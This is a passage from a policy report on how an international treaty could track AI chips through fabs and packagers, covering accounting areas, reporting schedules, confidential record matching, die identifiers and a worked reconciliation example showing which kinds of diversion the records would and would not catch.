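One account for a whole company is the cheaper design. TSMC, for example, would report the wafers it started, the packages and wafers it delivered to others, and its total stock. Under nuclear safeguards rules, the IAEA may similarly combine several sites into one accounting area if it can still verify what it needs to. A single account also reveals less about how work moves within the company.

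But it would hide the handoff that matters most here. If TSMC made a wafer in Arizona and packaged its dies in Taiwan, the wafer would never leave the account. It would still count as stock while on the aircraft, and nobody would file a receipt to compare with the fab's dispatch note. Inspectors would learn of a loss only at the next full count, which would have to cover every site at once to rule out borrowing between them.

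With one account per building, the same journey produces two records, made by different staff on different continents. Although both records come from one company, a manager who wanted to divert a wafer would need help at both ends, and an inspector who found a gap would know which leg to investigate. Separate accounts also create more paperwork and more false alarms. In the earlier example, 800 carriers a month travel on each of three legs, producing 4,800 dispatch and receipt records a month. Computers can easily match that many, but people would have to follow up the mismatches.

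Separate accounts for each building therefore seem clearly better. A building that both sorts wafers and packages dies should have two accounts, because sorting determines which dies are good and packaging uses them up. Small laboratories that hold a few engineering samples don't each need a full account. They could be grouped together, as the IAEA groups a state's minor holders of nuclear material into a single "catch-all" area. The chip designer should also report, even if it has no factory, because its records often cover every site.

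### Who files, and how often

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry in which chipmakers and fabs report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. This registry would miss independent sort houses and packagers, which neither make wafers nor sell chips. Every site that holds wafers, dies or unfinished packages should have to report, whoever owns them. Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits in their fab inspections, and an auditor could check the closing stock in each account.

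Nuclear reports pass through governments. The plant operator keeps the records, a national or regional authority turns them into reports, and the IAEA compares the reports with the records on site. This makes each state legally responsible for its companies, but it also lets a dishonest state edit the figures. Chip sites could instead file directly with the inspectorate and send a copy to their government, which would have to certify the totals later. Any figure the government altered would then conflict with one the inspectorate already had.

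Taiwan needs its own arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign as a state. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA even though it is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

The deadlines in the draft agreement are designed mainly for data centres. States would update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A 90-day interval is too long for a packaging line, because packaging and testing normally take weeks. Someone who stole dies just after one report could have working accelerators before the next. The quarterly reports that US export rules require from some chip companies have the same weakness. Giving 14 days' notice of each transfer would be awkward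 for a fab that ships every day, but a rolling two-week schedule of planned shipments would give inspectors the same warning.

A workable timetable might have three parts:

- Sites report each dispatch and receipt on the day it happens, and the inspectorate queries any shipment that has no receipt a few days after it was due.
- Each site closes its books every month, with a stock count that inspectors can attend.
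- All the sites in a chain count their stock on the same day once or twice a year.

Most chip plants already track lots by computer, so the daily reports should cost little. The stock counts are the expensive part.

### Who may see the records

A full set of accounts would contain closely guarded industry secrets. Anyone who saw it could calculate the foundry's yield by dividing good dies by die positions. They could also see from the shipments who the foundry's customers are and how much each is buying, months before any product goes on sale. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would jointly oversee the inspectorate while also verifying each other independently, so companies in each country would fear that their figures might reach competitors in the other.

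States have disclosed more sensitive information before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But companies may resist disclosure more than militaries did, because commercial rivals could profit from the information.

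Under open filing, the inspectorate receives readable records and promises to keep them confidential. It can then look for patterns, such as a sort house whose yield drops whenever a certain shift is working. However, a database leak could expose all the records.

Alternatively, a neutral body can match coded records. The sender and receiver each use the same one-way function to turn the details of a shipment into a code. The neutral body sees only the codes and reports any without a match. The function needs a secret key that the companies share and the neutral body lacks. Otherwise, because serial numbers run in sequence, anyone with the list of codes could try all the likely numbers until the codes matched.

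Encryption can also protect the balance itself. In what cryptographers call a commitment scheme, a site publishes a number $C(a)$ that hides the quantity $a$ but prevents the site from changing it later. Some of these schemes have the property that

$$C(a) \times C(b) = C(a+b)$$

A site could publish commitments to its opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock. The neutral body would multiply the first two commitments together and divide by the other two to get a commitment to $U$. The site could then prove that $U$ is zero without revealing any of the four quantities.

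This would only prove that the records agree with each other. If two sites conspire to leave out the same wafer, their records will still match. If a sort house records good dies as rejects, its records will also balance, because the rejects are still in its stock. The best clue to that fraud is an unusual yield, but yield is the figure the companies most want to hide.

Nuclear safeguards offer a compromise. A state can ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that the IAEA measures what goes in and comes out without studying the process. A similar area at a sort house could protect the test program, but it should not cover the test results. Sites could file their wafer and package counts openly and keep the wafer maps in the building, where inspectors could read them. Each site would publish a commitment to every map on the day of the test, so that it couldn't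 rewrite the map before an inspection. Encrypted matching would then be most useful for customer names and for states that refuse open filing.

### How small a loss must be caught

The strictest goal comes from Scher and colleagues' draft, which limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. They chose this limit partly because of how long a cluster that size would take to train a model. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations, the point at which the draft requires monitoring, and about two years to reach $10^{24}$, above which it bans training. They also note that few private individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025, and that finding smaller clusters would be increasingly impractical. But they accept that the limit might have to fall, for example to eight.

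One wafer is enough to exceed the limit. The 45 good H100 dies in the earlier example are nearly three times the limit, and the yield would have to fall below about 26 per cent for a wafer to stay within it. A wafer of newer chips would also exceed it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts eight of Nvidia's B200s, two-die Blackwell packages, at about 18 H100-equivalents, so the 22 packages from one wafer would come to about 50.

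Other proposals would exempt larger clusters. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* would require licences from $10^{17}$ operations per second and *Keep the Future Human* from $10^{18}$, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. There is also a case for tolerating losses of several thousand chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable from outside if nobody is deliberately hiding them, so the accounts would mainly need to stop a cheat from acquiring enough chips to build one. They also estimate that about a million existing AI chips may have no traceable owner. While that is true, a government that wants 17 secret accelerators can get them much more easily elsewhere than by diverting them from a packaging plant.

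The table compares four goals for the example fab. It assumes that a cheat hides the whole year's loss by recording good dies as rejects, and that each wafer has 20 real rejects, or 4.8 million a year. To have a probability $P$ of finding at least one of $k$ false rejects, inspectors must retest a random fraction of about

$$f = 1 - (1-P)^{1/k}$$

of all rejects. The table uses $P = 0.95$. The last column applies Scher and colleagues' assumptions about training speed to the number of chips lost.

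| H100 dies lost in a year | Wafers needed | Share of good dies | Rejects to retest in a year | Time for the lost chips to reach $10^{24}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0.00016% | 775,000 | 23 months |
| 100 | 3 | 0.0009% | 142,000 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.009% | 14,000 | 12 days |
| 5,000 | 112 | 0.05% | 2,900 | 2 days |

Meeting the strict goal would require inspectors to retest about one reject in six while the dies were still on the wafer and nobody could have swapped them. Lowering the detection probability from 95 to 90 per cent would save only about a fifth of the work. A single good die among the rejects wouldn't prove fraud, because test machines reject some working dies even when nobody is cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking still works in principle as the threshold falls, because it follows every chip individually. This is true of the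 counts, but the work of checking the labels rises steeply.

The looser goal requires faster detection. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could pass the banned threshold within days of being switched on, so most of the warning inspectors would get comes from the weeks that packaging takes. The IAEA uses similar reasoning to decide how quickly it must detect a loss of nuclear material. It estimates that plutonium metal could become a weapon component in 7 to 10 days and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months, assuming that the necessary plants already exist. Finished packages likewise need the closest watch because they are ready to use, while sorted dies and whole wafers would give inspectors a few more weeks. Detecting a loss of 17 dies is less urgent, but inspectors would still want to know soon, before the site throws away the used tape and overwrites its camera footage.

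The inspectorate can set different goals for different checks. Counting wafers and dies exactly takes little effort, so even a gap of one die should trigger an inquiry. The looser goal is more sensible for retesting, at least in the first years, while so many older chips are still unaccounted for. The nuclear record gives some support for starting this way, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Sites should still keep every wafer map from the beginning, because inspectors can't tighten the checks on old production if the records are gone.

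How high the probability of detection should be is a political question, as Parshall says of the search for hidden clusters. He uses a simple model in which a rational cheat goes ahead only if

$$P(\text{caught}) < \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain} + \text{penalty}}$$

A 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating if the gain equals the penalty, but inspectors need a 95 per cent chance of catching it if the gain is 19 times the penalty. A government that thinks advanced AI would decide its future may see the gain as enormous, so heavier penalties could matter as much as better chip accounting.

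### One cluster is not a year's allowance

The draft would track every new AI chip, so strictly the permitted loss from production is zero. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to a single cluster and does not allow a packaging plant to lose 16 a year. In practice the inspectorate will miss some losses, and has to decide how many it can accept.

Small clusters can train a model together without sharing a building or having very fast connections. In distributed training, each cluster trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally. Parshall calculates how many sites, each just within the draft's limits on computing power and memory, would be needed to finish a large training run in two years. A run of $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the banned threshold, would take 15 sites, or 240 H100s. A run of $10^{26}$ would take 298 sites, or nearly 4,800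 H100s. At 45 good dies per wafer, the smaller run would need six wafers and the larger one about 106. The draft forbids networking small clusters in this way, but no one can learn from the accounts where a missing die went.

Losses also build up over time. If stolen chips remain useful for four years and the inspectorate wants to keep the hidden total below 240, it can tolerate an average loss of 60 chips a year. That is little more than the number of good dies on one wafer. A ceiling of 5,000 allows 1,250 a year. Either allowance has to cover all of a country's sites combined. If ten plants could each lose 60 dies a year without a response, the country could hide 600 a year.

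The IAEA makes a related distinction between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant amount at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up over an accounting period. A chip inspectorate needs a limit for each. A sudden loss of several carriers should stop shipments on that route within days. For slow losses, the inspectorate should add up the unexplained differences from every account in the country and carry the total forward from year to year, because resetting it each January would leave out earlier losses.

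## Keeping track of each wafer and die as it changes form

Swapped wafers and false rejects leave the count correct, so inspectors also need to know which wafer or die they are looking at and where it has been. The chip industry already identifies wafers and dies in several ways, mostly to trace defects and fight counterfeits, but these methods generally rely on the manufacturer being honest.

### Wafer numbers, lot records and maps

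Either the fab or the supplier of the blank silicon uses a laser to engrave a number on each wafer, so cameras can read it from early in production. The number is typically 18 characters long, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*. SEMI, a trade association that writes many of the standards for chip factories, also has a standard for a small machine-readable code on the back of 300 mm wafers, the *Specification for Back Surface Marking of Double-Side Polished Wafers*. The code contains error correction, so it can remain readable after a scratch. But anyone with a suitable laser could forge the code by engraving it on another wafer.

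The fab's software keeps a history of each lot, but wafers don't always stay with their lot. Dieter Rathei, who runs the software firm DR Yield, explains in the same Semiconductor Engineering article that a fab may split off a single wafer for extra processing or rework, and that the wafer can be followed by its individual number. The lot record is an ordinary database entry that the fab can change at any time, and a change could go unnoticed unless somebody else has a copy.

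The wafer map is a file that records each die's x and y coordinates. The company that does the wafer sort can easily edit it.

Wafer maps can disagree even when nobody has falsified them, because machines number the die positions differently. Sun (2026), in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142*, reports that the coordinates in wafer test data depend on the test machine and its settings, and probably don't match those that assembly machines use. Suppose a packager reads a map one column out of place, on a wafer with 45 good dies and 20 rejects. If the rejects are scattered at random, about 14 of the 45 dies its machine picks will be rejects. The mistake would soon cause a cluster of failures at final test, but a dishonest site could also falsely blame a suspicious record on a coordinate error.

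SEMI is working on a standard way to convert between coordinate systems. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025) scheduled a vote for July 2025, and Sun later gave the date as August and September 2026. Mistakes in coordinates are easy to make. According to SEMI's *Record of Line-item Letter Ballot Review by TC Chapter for Procedural Review* (2026), a reviewer from the machine maker Besi noticed that the y-axis in one of the mapping standard's figures was one place out of position. Until a common system exists, each site should have to file its coordinate system with the inspectorate and mark a few recognisable positions on every product, so that inspectors can line up the maps.

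### Codes and fingerprints inside the die

The fab prints the same pattern for every die on a wafer, so the pattern can't give each die its own number. Instead, the test machine usually writes a number during wafer sort, often by blowing tiny fuses in the die. Semiconductor Engineering calls this an electronic chip ID and says it contains the lot, the wafer number, the x-y position and the test program. The die therefore carries a record of its origin after the wafer is cut up. To read the ID, someone has to power the die and run the right program through its contacts.

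A blown fuse can't be restored, but an intact one can be blown later unless the design prevents it. If a blown fuse stands for 1, someone could change 0101 to 0111 but not to 0001. Designers can expose such changes by storing the opposite of each bit beside it. Blowing an extra fuse would then leave a pair with two ones, which a valid record never contains.

Some later changes are legitimate. Nvidia says that on certain Hopper processors, the generation that includes the H100, diagnostics run before a return can blow fuses to disable a faulty memory channel. This alters the measurements used in authenticity checks, so a genuine processor can fail them. Inspectors should treat such a failure as a reason to look further, not as proof of fraud.

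A fuse code is only data, so whoever controls the test machine can write the same code into two dies. Cryptography makes copying harder because a counterfeiter would need a secret key as well as the serial number. Each H100 has its own key and a public certificate that others can check with Nvidia. But the manufacturer still issues the identity. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, which covers an open design for a chip's security block, the chipmaker programs the fuses and provides the certificate during manufacturing.

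A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by using random differences that arise as the fab makes the chip. The most common type uses SRAM, the fast memory on almost all digital chips. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its transistors usually push it to the same value each time. The pattern of values works as a fingerprint. Some cells are so evenly balanced that their values change from one start-up to the next, so software has to correct for them.

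Semiconductor Engineering gives 256 or 1,024 bytes as the usual sizes. The larger size holds 8,192 bits, and two unrelated chips should differ in about half of them, or 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 45. If a tenth of the bits changed between readings of the same chip (an assumed figure), those readings would differ in about 820 bits. A limit of 2,000 differences would then distinguish the same chip from an unrelated one with almost no risk of a mistake.

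The manufacturer can't choose this pattern, which is a big advantage if the manufacturer might be cheating. Geert-Jan Schrijen of Intrinsic ID, which sells the technology, says it also works on existing chips that contain SRAM. The pattern doesn't show which wafer a die came from, so someone trustworthy has to read it at wafer sort and record it with the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer.

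| Identifier | Who creates it | When it can first be read | Can it be copied or altered? | Readable if the die is dead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer number | Silicon supplier or fab | Early in production | Yes, with a suitable laser | Yes, until thinning or dicing removes it |
| Lot record | Fab | From the start of the lot | Yes, by the fab | Yes |
| Wafer map | Company doing the sort | After wafer sort | Yes, by that company | Yes |
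| Fuse code | Company doing the sort | During wafer sort | Easily copied when written; intact fuses may be blown later | No |
| Certificate and secret key | Chip designer or its contractor | Once installed | Hard to copy, but the issuer can create extra ones | No |
| SRAM fingerprint | Nobody; it arises in the fab | First time the die has power | Very hard to copy; the filed reading can be falsified | No |
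| Package mark | Packager | Near the end of packaging | Yes, with a suitable laser | Yes |

### Carrying the identity through dicing and assembly

The wafer can lose its number even before dicing, because thinning grinds away any code engraved on its back. Keyence's *Laser Marking Wafers In The Semiconductor Industry* lists after grinding as a common time to mark the wafer again. Packagers also mount the wafer on tape stretched across a frame, and the frame can have its own number. Either way, someone must record the wafer's identity before the old code disappears. Inspectors should watch this step to prevent wafer swaps.

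After dicing, a die's position on the tape identifies it until a machine lifts it off. Siemens' *Single device tracking* (2026) describes two ways to track it. The packager can put a serial number on every die, but there may be no room for it, the marking may affect quality, and every machine needs a reader. Or the packager can record each move, for example from position (x, y) on wafer 123 to position (p, q) on strip ABC.

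Dave Huntley of the software firm PDF Solutions calls a recorded location a virtual identifier, as opposed to a physical one that someone can read or measure. Virtual identifiers take up no space on the die. But if a worker drops a tray or loads it backwards, the record no longer matches the dies, and only a physical identifier can correct it.

Assembly then combines several dies into one package. For a two-die processor like Blackwell, with invented numbers, the full chain of records might run as follows:

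1. The die at position (4, 7) on wafer A-18 passes wafer sort, and the test machine writes the wafer and position into its fuses.
2. The packager mounts wafer A-18 on frame F-52 and dices it.
3. A machine moves the die from F-52 (4, 7) to pocket 3 of tray T-9.
4. Another machine places it on the left of site 11 on interposer wafer N-6. A die from wafer A-21, position (2, 5), goes on the right, with eight numbered HBM stacks around them.
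5. A saw cuts up the interposer wafer, and the module from site 11 goes onto substrate S-4410.
6. A laser marks the finished package with serial number P-90017.

Linking these entries gives a short record that an inspector can use:

$$\text{P-90017} \rightarrow \{\text{A-18 }(4,7),\ \text{A-21 }(2,5)\}$$

She can trace any package back to the wafer positions its dies came from, or trace each die on a wafer to where it went. No position may appear under two serial numbers, and every package of this type must have two positions. A record that named only the lot would be far less useful, because a lot of 25 wafers has about 1,625 positions.

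Packagers already keep records of this kind. UTAC's *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023) explains that a laser engraves a code on the substrate, and that software links each die's position on the wafer to its position on the substrate when a machine attaches it. Gerard John, a senior director at Amkor, says each substrate arrives there with a square code of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 dots. Cameras scan the code at every stage, and at the end the company links it to a new barcode on the package.

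The weak points are the links between systems. Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain* notes that companies add new identifiers at different stages, and keeping them all connected can quickly become unmanageable. In the example above, one missing entry would break the link between the package and its wafers, although someone could restore it by reading the fuse codes if both dies still worked.

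### Standards for the records

The most relevant standard is E142, which defines the data for maps of wafers, frames, strips and trays. SEMI first published it in 2005, and the latest edition dates from February 2025. In May 2026 a SEMI committee approved one set of amendments and sent another back for rework. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* describes how the same data model can cover everything from a wafer to a package with several dies to a circuit board. The model can also link each shipment's parts list to the items that arrived from suppliers.

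SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019), known as T23, sets minimum requirements for a device's identity from manufacturing to the final system. SEMI's *Specification for Device Marking*, or T19, covers marks on both bare dies and packages. Once the package is on a board, the relevant standard is the *Standard for Manufacturing and Supply Chain Traceability of Electronic Products* (2023) from IPC, a trade association for electronics assembly. It bases its minimum requirements on perceived risk. The previous edition (IPC, 2020) defined four levels of traceability.

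| Standard | What it covers | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI T7 | Codes on the backs of wafers | May 2016, reapproved April 2022 |
| SEMI E142 | Maps of wafers, frames, strips and trays | February 2025 |
| SEMI T19 | Marks on dies and packages | March 2011, reapproved June 2023 |
| SEMI T23 | Identity of a single device along the supply chain | April 2020 |
| SEMI T25 | Blockchain records for the supply chain | April 2024 |
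| SEMI T26 | Shared ledgers for the supply chain | September 2025 |
| IPC-1782B | Tracing of parts and processes in board assembly | September 2023 |

A treaty could use these formats instead of new ones, but it would have to make E142 compulsory. Semiconductor Engineering reports that packagers have been slow to adopt E142 because their profit margins are thin. Huntley says in the same article that this is changing because firms without it are now losing business.

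Another reason for the chip designer to report is that the packager's files alone may be incomplete. In explaining the draft that became T23, SEMI says that foundries send manufacturing reports on individual dies straight to the designer, partly because the packager may not know what the dies do and the designer may not want it to know.

### What manufacturers trace today

Carmakers have pushed hardest for tracing individual dies, because recalls are expensive. *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability (ULT) in Automotive Packaging* (Sattu, 2020) cites warranty claims of about 40 billion dollars a year across the industry, and one European carmaker's estimate that chip failures cause nearly 4 per cent of its warranty costs. If that share held across the industry, chip failures would cost carmakers about 1.6 billion dollars a year.

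Amkor, where Sattu works, keeps automotive records that include the wafer number, the die's position, the strip or substrate, and the machines used at each step. It keeps them for at least 15 years, compared with 5 years for commercial products. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Need For Traceability In Auto Chips* describes a supplier that promises customers they can trace a module back to wafer sort within seconds.

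Defence buyers want the same thing, and Semiconductor Engineering quotes Lee Harrison of Siemens saying that they are prepared to pay for it. This is good evidence of demand, but it does not show what share of defence chips has a complete record.

For AI accelerators, the best public evidence is TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management*, an undated page about its factories. TSMC calls tracing by lot or wafer "insufficient" for packaging and says it can map each die to its position on the fab's wafer. It prints an individual barcode on every package, linked to what it calls a product resume, with the source wafer position, test grades, process history and machine logs.

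The page doesn't name any products, but TSMC would have little reason to leave out the expensive packages it makes for AI companies. According to Harrison, the largest data-centre operators also want traceable chips, because some processors produce wrong answers without any error message and the operators need to find the cause. Much of the necessary data on AI accelerators therefore probably already exists. TSMC does not publish the share of packages with complete records or the rate of wrong links, and an inspectorate would need to measure both before relying on the system.

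It would also need to change how long companies keep the data. Amkor keeps data on commercial products for five years, only slightly longer than the four-year useful life assumed earlier for stolen chips, so the evidence could be gone by the time a late investigation began. The 15 years that carmakers require would be a more sensible minimum.

### What inspectors can check for themselves

All of these records come from the companies under inspection. The simplest independent test is to pick working packages at random, power them up on the inspectorate's own equipment, and compare the fuse codes with the package marks and the filed records. If one link in a hundred is false, reading 300 packages gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false link. If one in 10,000 is false, inspectors would have to read about 30,000 packages for the same chance. At two dies per package, the fab in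 the earlier example supplies enough good dies for 5.4 million packages a year, so even the larger sample is less than 1 per cent of a year's output.

But the inspectors would depend on the designer for the program that reads the fuse codes, and a dishonest designer could supply one that gives false answers. The inspectors should therefore obtain the program before they choose the sample. Reading SRAM fingerprints as well would make cheating harder. If inspectors had recorded the fingerprints at wafer sort, they could later confirm that a package contained the same dies without relying on the fuse codes.

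Checking the manufacturer's certificate is slower. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer asks whether two H100 cards with odd stickers are genuine. According to the reply, the buyer would need a server with a compatible processor, special security settings and a virtual machine to run Nvidia's checking software. Even a successful check would establish authenticity only "to a degree of certainty".

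None of this works on a die that won't power up. UTAC notes that the mark on a failed package is normally still readable. An inspector can use the mark to find the packager's record, but not to confirm that the dies inside are the ones listed. An X-ray might show that the package contains two dies, but not which two. If someone replaced good dies with dead ones before packaging and then recorded the package as a failure, the package mark would look normal.

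There are a few possible remedies:

- Inspectors can check dead dies while they are still on the wafer or the dicing tape, where position is enough to identify them.
- They can open a small sample of dead packages and compare visible defects with the fab's inspection images. This might identify some dies, but it would destroy the package and would need testing first.
- They can add marks of their own that don't need power. Steve Walters of Aerocyonics says that his company's laser-made tags can be read by X-ray or terahertz scanner even inside a package. DUST Identity uses patterns of tiny diamond particles, which a reader checks optically.

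Marks made by inspectors are attractive because the manufacturer wouldn't control them. However, the claims about this technology come from companies that sell it, and chip designers would want proof that the marks didn't damage their processors. Starting with trays and finished packages would be sensible.

Secret production is harder to catch this way. A fab that made an undeclared wafer could give it the number of a declared one, and the company doing the sort could copy the declared wafer's fuse codes too. Inspectors would notice only if they read both packages with the same code. If they read a random tenth of all packages, including the secret ones, they would have a 1% chance of catching any given pair. With 1,000 such pairs, they would almost certainly find at least one. But if the secret packages went straight to a hidden data centre, inspectors would never read them and so would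 find no pairs.

The inspectorate could also monitor how certificates are issued. Nvidia describes a separate certificate issuer for each facility that makes its network switch trays. If AI processors used a similar arrangement, each issuer could log every certificate it signed and send the log to the inspectorate, which would compare the number of certificates with the number of declared packages. This would expose a company that gave undeclared processors valid identities. However, a government that controlled both the designer and the data centre could evade this check by running processors without valid identities.

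Existing security features offer limited protection against such an opponent. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Identifiers are therefore much better at confirming the recorded movements of declared dies than at revealing undeclared ones.

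### Shared ledgers

A shared ledger is a database of which several organisations each keep an identical copy. In a blockchain, the most familiar kind, each new block of entries contains a short code computed from the previous block. If someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match, and the other copies show the original entry.

SEMI has two standards for tracking wafers and dies. T25 (SEMI, 2024), written for blockchains, covers the supply chain after the fab has finished production. T26, the *Specification for Electronic Supply Chain Traceability Using Distributed Ledger Technology* (SEMI, 2025), covers the supply chain from blank wafers through the fab, wafer test, assembly and final test to distribution. It lists compliance with export rules among its uses. Researchers have proposed similar systems for packages with several dies. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D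 IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), for example, describes a system that would trace both the finished package and the dies inside it.

When SEMI's traceability committee in Japan voted on additions to T25 in March 2026, the equipment makers ASML and Lam Research objected. According to the committee's *Record of Line-item Letter Ballot Review by TC Chapter for Procedural Review* (2026), they argued that existing labels already satisfied their customers and that the standard would add costs for unclear benefits. The committee set the objections aside because T25 doesn't deal with labels, and approved the additions without resolving the question about benefits.

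For a treaty, the main benefit would be that nobody could secretly rewrite an entry, such as a wafer map filed on the day of the test. But if a company had entered a good die as a reject, or a fab had left out a wafer, every copy of the ledger would be wrong in the same way.

The entries therefore need outside checks. According to SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD recommends both cryptographic signatures and third-party audits, so that companies aren't just vouching for their own data. A signature identifies who made an entry, and an auditor can compare the entry with the actual wafer.

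An ordinary database at the inspectorate, with dated copies that companies can't edit, would give most of the protection of a shared ledger and be simpler to run. A shared ledger would be worth the extra trouble mainly if the United States and China didn't trust a single body to keep the records. Each country could hold its own copy, with the commercially sensitive parts encrypted, and neither could change an entry without the other noticing.

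## Reconciling the counts, with a worked example

Once every building keeps an account and every wafer has a number, an inspector can add up a month's records and check whether everything the fab shipped was packaged, rejected or kept in stock. The example below uses round numbers for a fictional month in which one fab and one packager make a processor like the H100, with a single die in each package. To keep the example short, the packager also does the wafer sort and the final test, and one account covers all its work. The calculation starts from the number of wafers the fab says it shipped and does not estimate how many it produced.

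### One invented month

The fab ships 1,000 wafers with 60 die positions each, so 60,000 dies enter the packager's account. At wafer sort 18,000 fail, which leaves 42,000 good dies, a yield of 70 per cent. The packager loses 500 good dies in dicing and placement and builds 41,500 packages. Of these, 1,245 (3 per cent) fail final test and 40,255 pass. The packager's stock of finished packages rises from 3,000 to 3,500 over the month, so 39,755 have shipped.

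| Dies to account for | Number | Where they went | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages in stock at the start | 3,000 | Failed wafer sort | 18,000 |
| Dies on wafers from the fab | 60,000 | Lost in dicing and placement | 500 |
| | | Failed final test | 1,245 |
| | | Shipped as working packages | 39,755 |
| | | Packages in stock at the end | 3,500 |
| **Total** | **63,000** | **Total** | **63,000** |

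The 19,745 failed and lost dies count as closing stock until an inspector has watched them being destroyed. The closing stock is therefore 23,245, and the material unaccounted for is 3,000 + 60,000 − 39,755 − 23,245 = 0.

This result is meaningful only if somebody counted each entry separately. The example found the shipments by subtraction, but an inspector would have to take them from dispatch notes and check them against the customers' receipts. If the packager worked out any entry by subtracting all the others from the total, the account would balance no matter what had gone missing. The IAEA calls nuclear entries that are open to this abuse, such as discarded material, "MUF tuners", because an operator can adjust them to get whatever figure he wants for material unaccounted for (MUF), unless inspectors verify them.

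The table also leaves out unfinished work, which would be one of the largest entries at a real plant. If packaging and testing take four weeks, about a month's worth of wafers, or roughly another 60,000 die positions, is on the line at any moment. Inspectors would have to count those too, in several different forms, on the day the books close.

### An extra wafer arrives

Suppose the packager receives 1,001 wafers although the fab listed only 1,000. If the packager is honest, its own account still balances, with 63,060 on each side, because the 60 extra dies are also counted as rejects, packages or stock. The inspectorate finds the discrepancy by comparing the two companies' books. The fab reports sending 60,000 die positions and the packager reports receiving 60,060, so the shipper-receiver difference is −60, which corresponds to one extra wafer.

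A dishonest packager could leave the wafer out of its receipts. But if it still recorded the packages and rejects that came from the wafer, its account would show 60 more dies going out than coming in. To keep its account consistent, it would have to hide the wafer, about 18 rejects and about 40 working packages. The fab and the packager would then be hiding the same wafer, and comparing their books would not reveal it.

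### Good dies become rejects on paper

Suppose that the fab is honest, but the packager records 1,200 working dies as sort failures and keeps them for a secret buyer. The declared rejects rise from 18,000 to 19,200, and the good dies fall to 40,800. If 500 dies are still lost in dicing and 3 per cent of packages still fail, the packager builds 40,300 packages, rejects 1,209 and ships 38,591. The right-hand column is now 19,200 + 500 + 1,209 + 38,591 + 3,500, which again comes to 63,000. The fab's shipments also match the packager's receipts. The only trace is a drop in yield from 70 to 68 per cent.

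That would be hard to notice from the yield. A fault in one machine can damage a whole lot, so the yield on 60,000 dies varies by much more than the 0.2 percentage points or so that would be typical if every die failed independently. An inspector would also need a month of honest figures for comparison. If the packager had cheated from the first day, 68 per cent would look like the normal yield for the product. Individual wafer maps help little, because the fraud adds an average of just over one reject per wafer.

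The IAEA lists overstating discards among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. According to its glossary, when the records are false but consistent, inspectors can detect the loss only by measuring the containers and comparing the results with what the operator declared. Inspectors tracking chips would likewise have to examine the rejects and compare them with the manufacturer's declarations.

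### A wafer goes to a plant nobody declared

In the last variation, the fab makes an extra wafer, leaves it out of its books and sends it to an undeclared packaging plant. The accounts of the fab and the declared packager still balance, because the fab records neither making nor shipping the wafer and the packager never receives it. Every figure in the table stays the same, including the 70 per cent yield. At the rates in the example, the wafer would supply about 40 working packages, two and a half times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. How realistic this is depends on whether a state could run such a plant unnoticed.

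According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an early nuclear inspection system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. The weapons programmes it missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Matching the records of declared chip plants checks correctness, but it can reveal an incomplete declaration only if a hidden wafer passes through a declared site that reports it.

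### What a balanced account proves

| What happened | Each company's own account | Fab's shipments against packager's receipts | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packager honestly records a wafer the fab did not list | Balances | 60 dies apart | Comparing the books |
| Packager records 1,200 good dies as rejects | Balances | Agree | Examining the rejects |
| Fab secretly sends a wafer to an undeclared plant | Balances | Agree | Evidence from outside the accounts |

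In general, reconciliation catches a false entry when two companies record the same event and only one of them falsifies its record. Both companies record each shipment, so a lie by one conflicts with the other's entry. A false sort result creates no such conflict, because only one company records it and every later company copies it. Reconciliation also misses a wafer that the fab hides if no declared site receives it, because there is no entry to compare.

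A balanced account still makes simple theft unlikely, whether from a carrier in transit or from a store of finished packages, because a thief would need help from record keepers at two companies. It also shows inspectors where to look next. If the fab's shipping list is complete and the customers confirm their deliveries, the main place left to hide a missing die is among the 19,745 that the packager says failed or broke.

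Sort results could have a second record too. If the test machine sent its raw output straight to the chip designer, the packager could not later change a pass to a fail without contradicting the designer's copy. The packager could still tamper with the machine, so this would reduce the need to examine rejects but not remove it.

### How many rejects to examine

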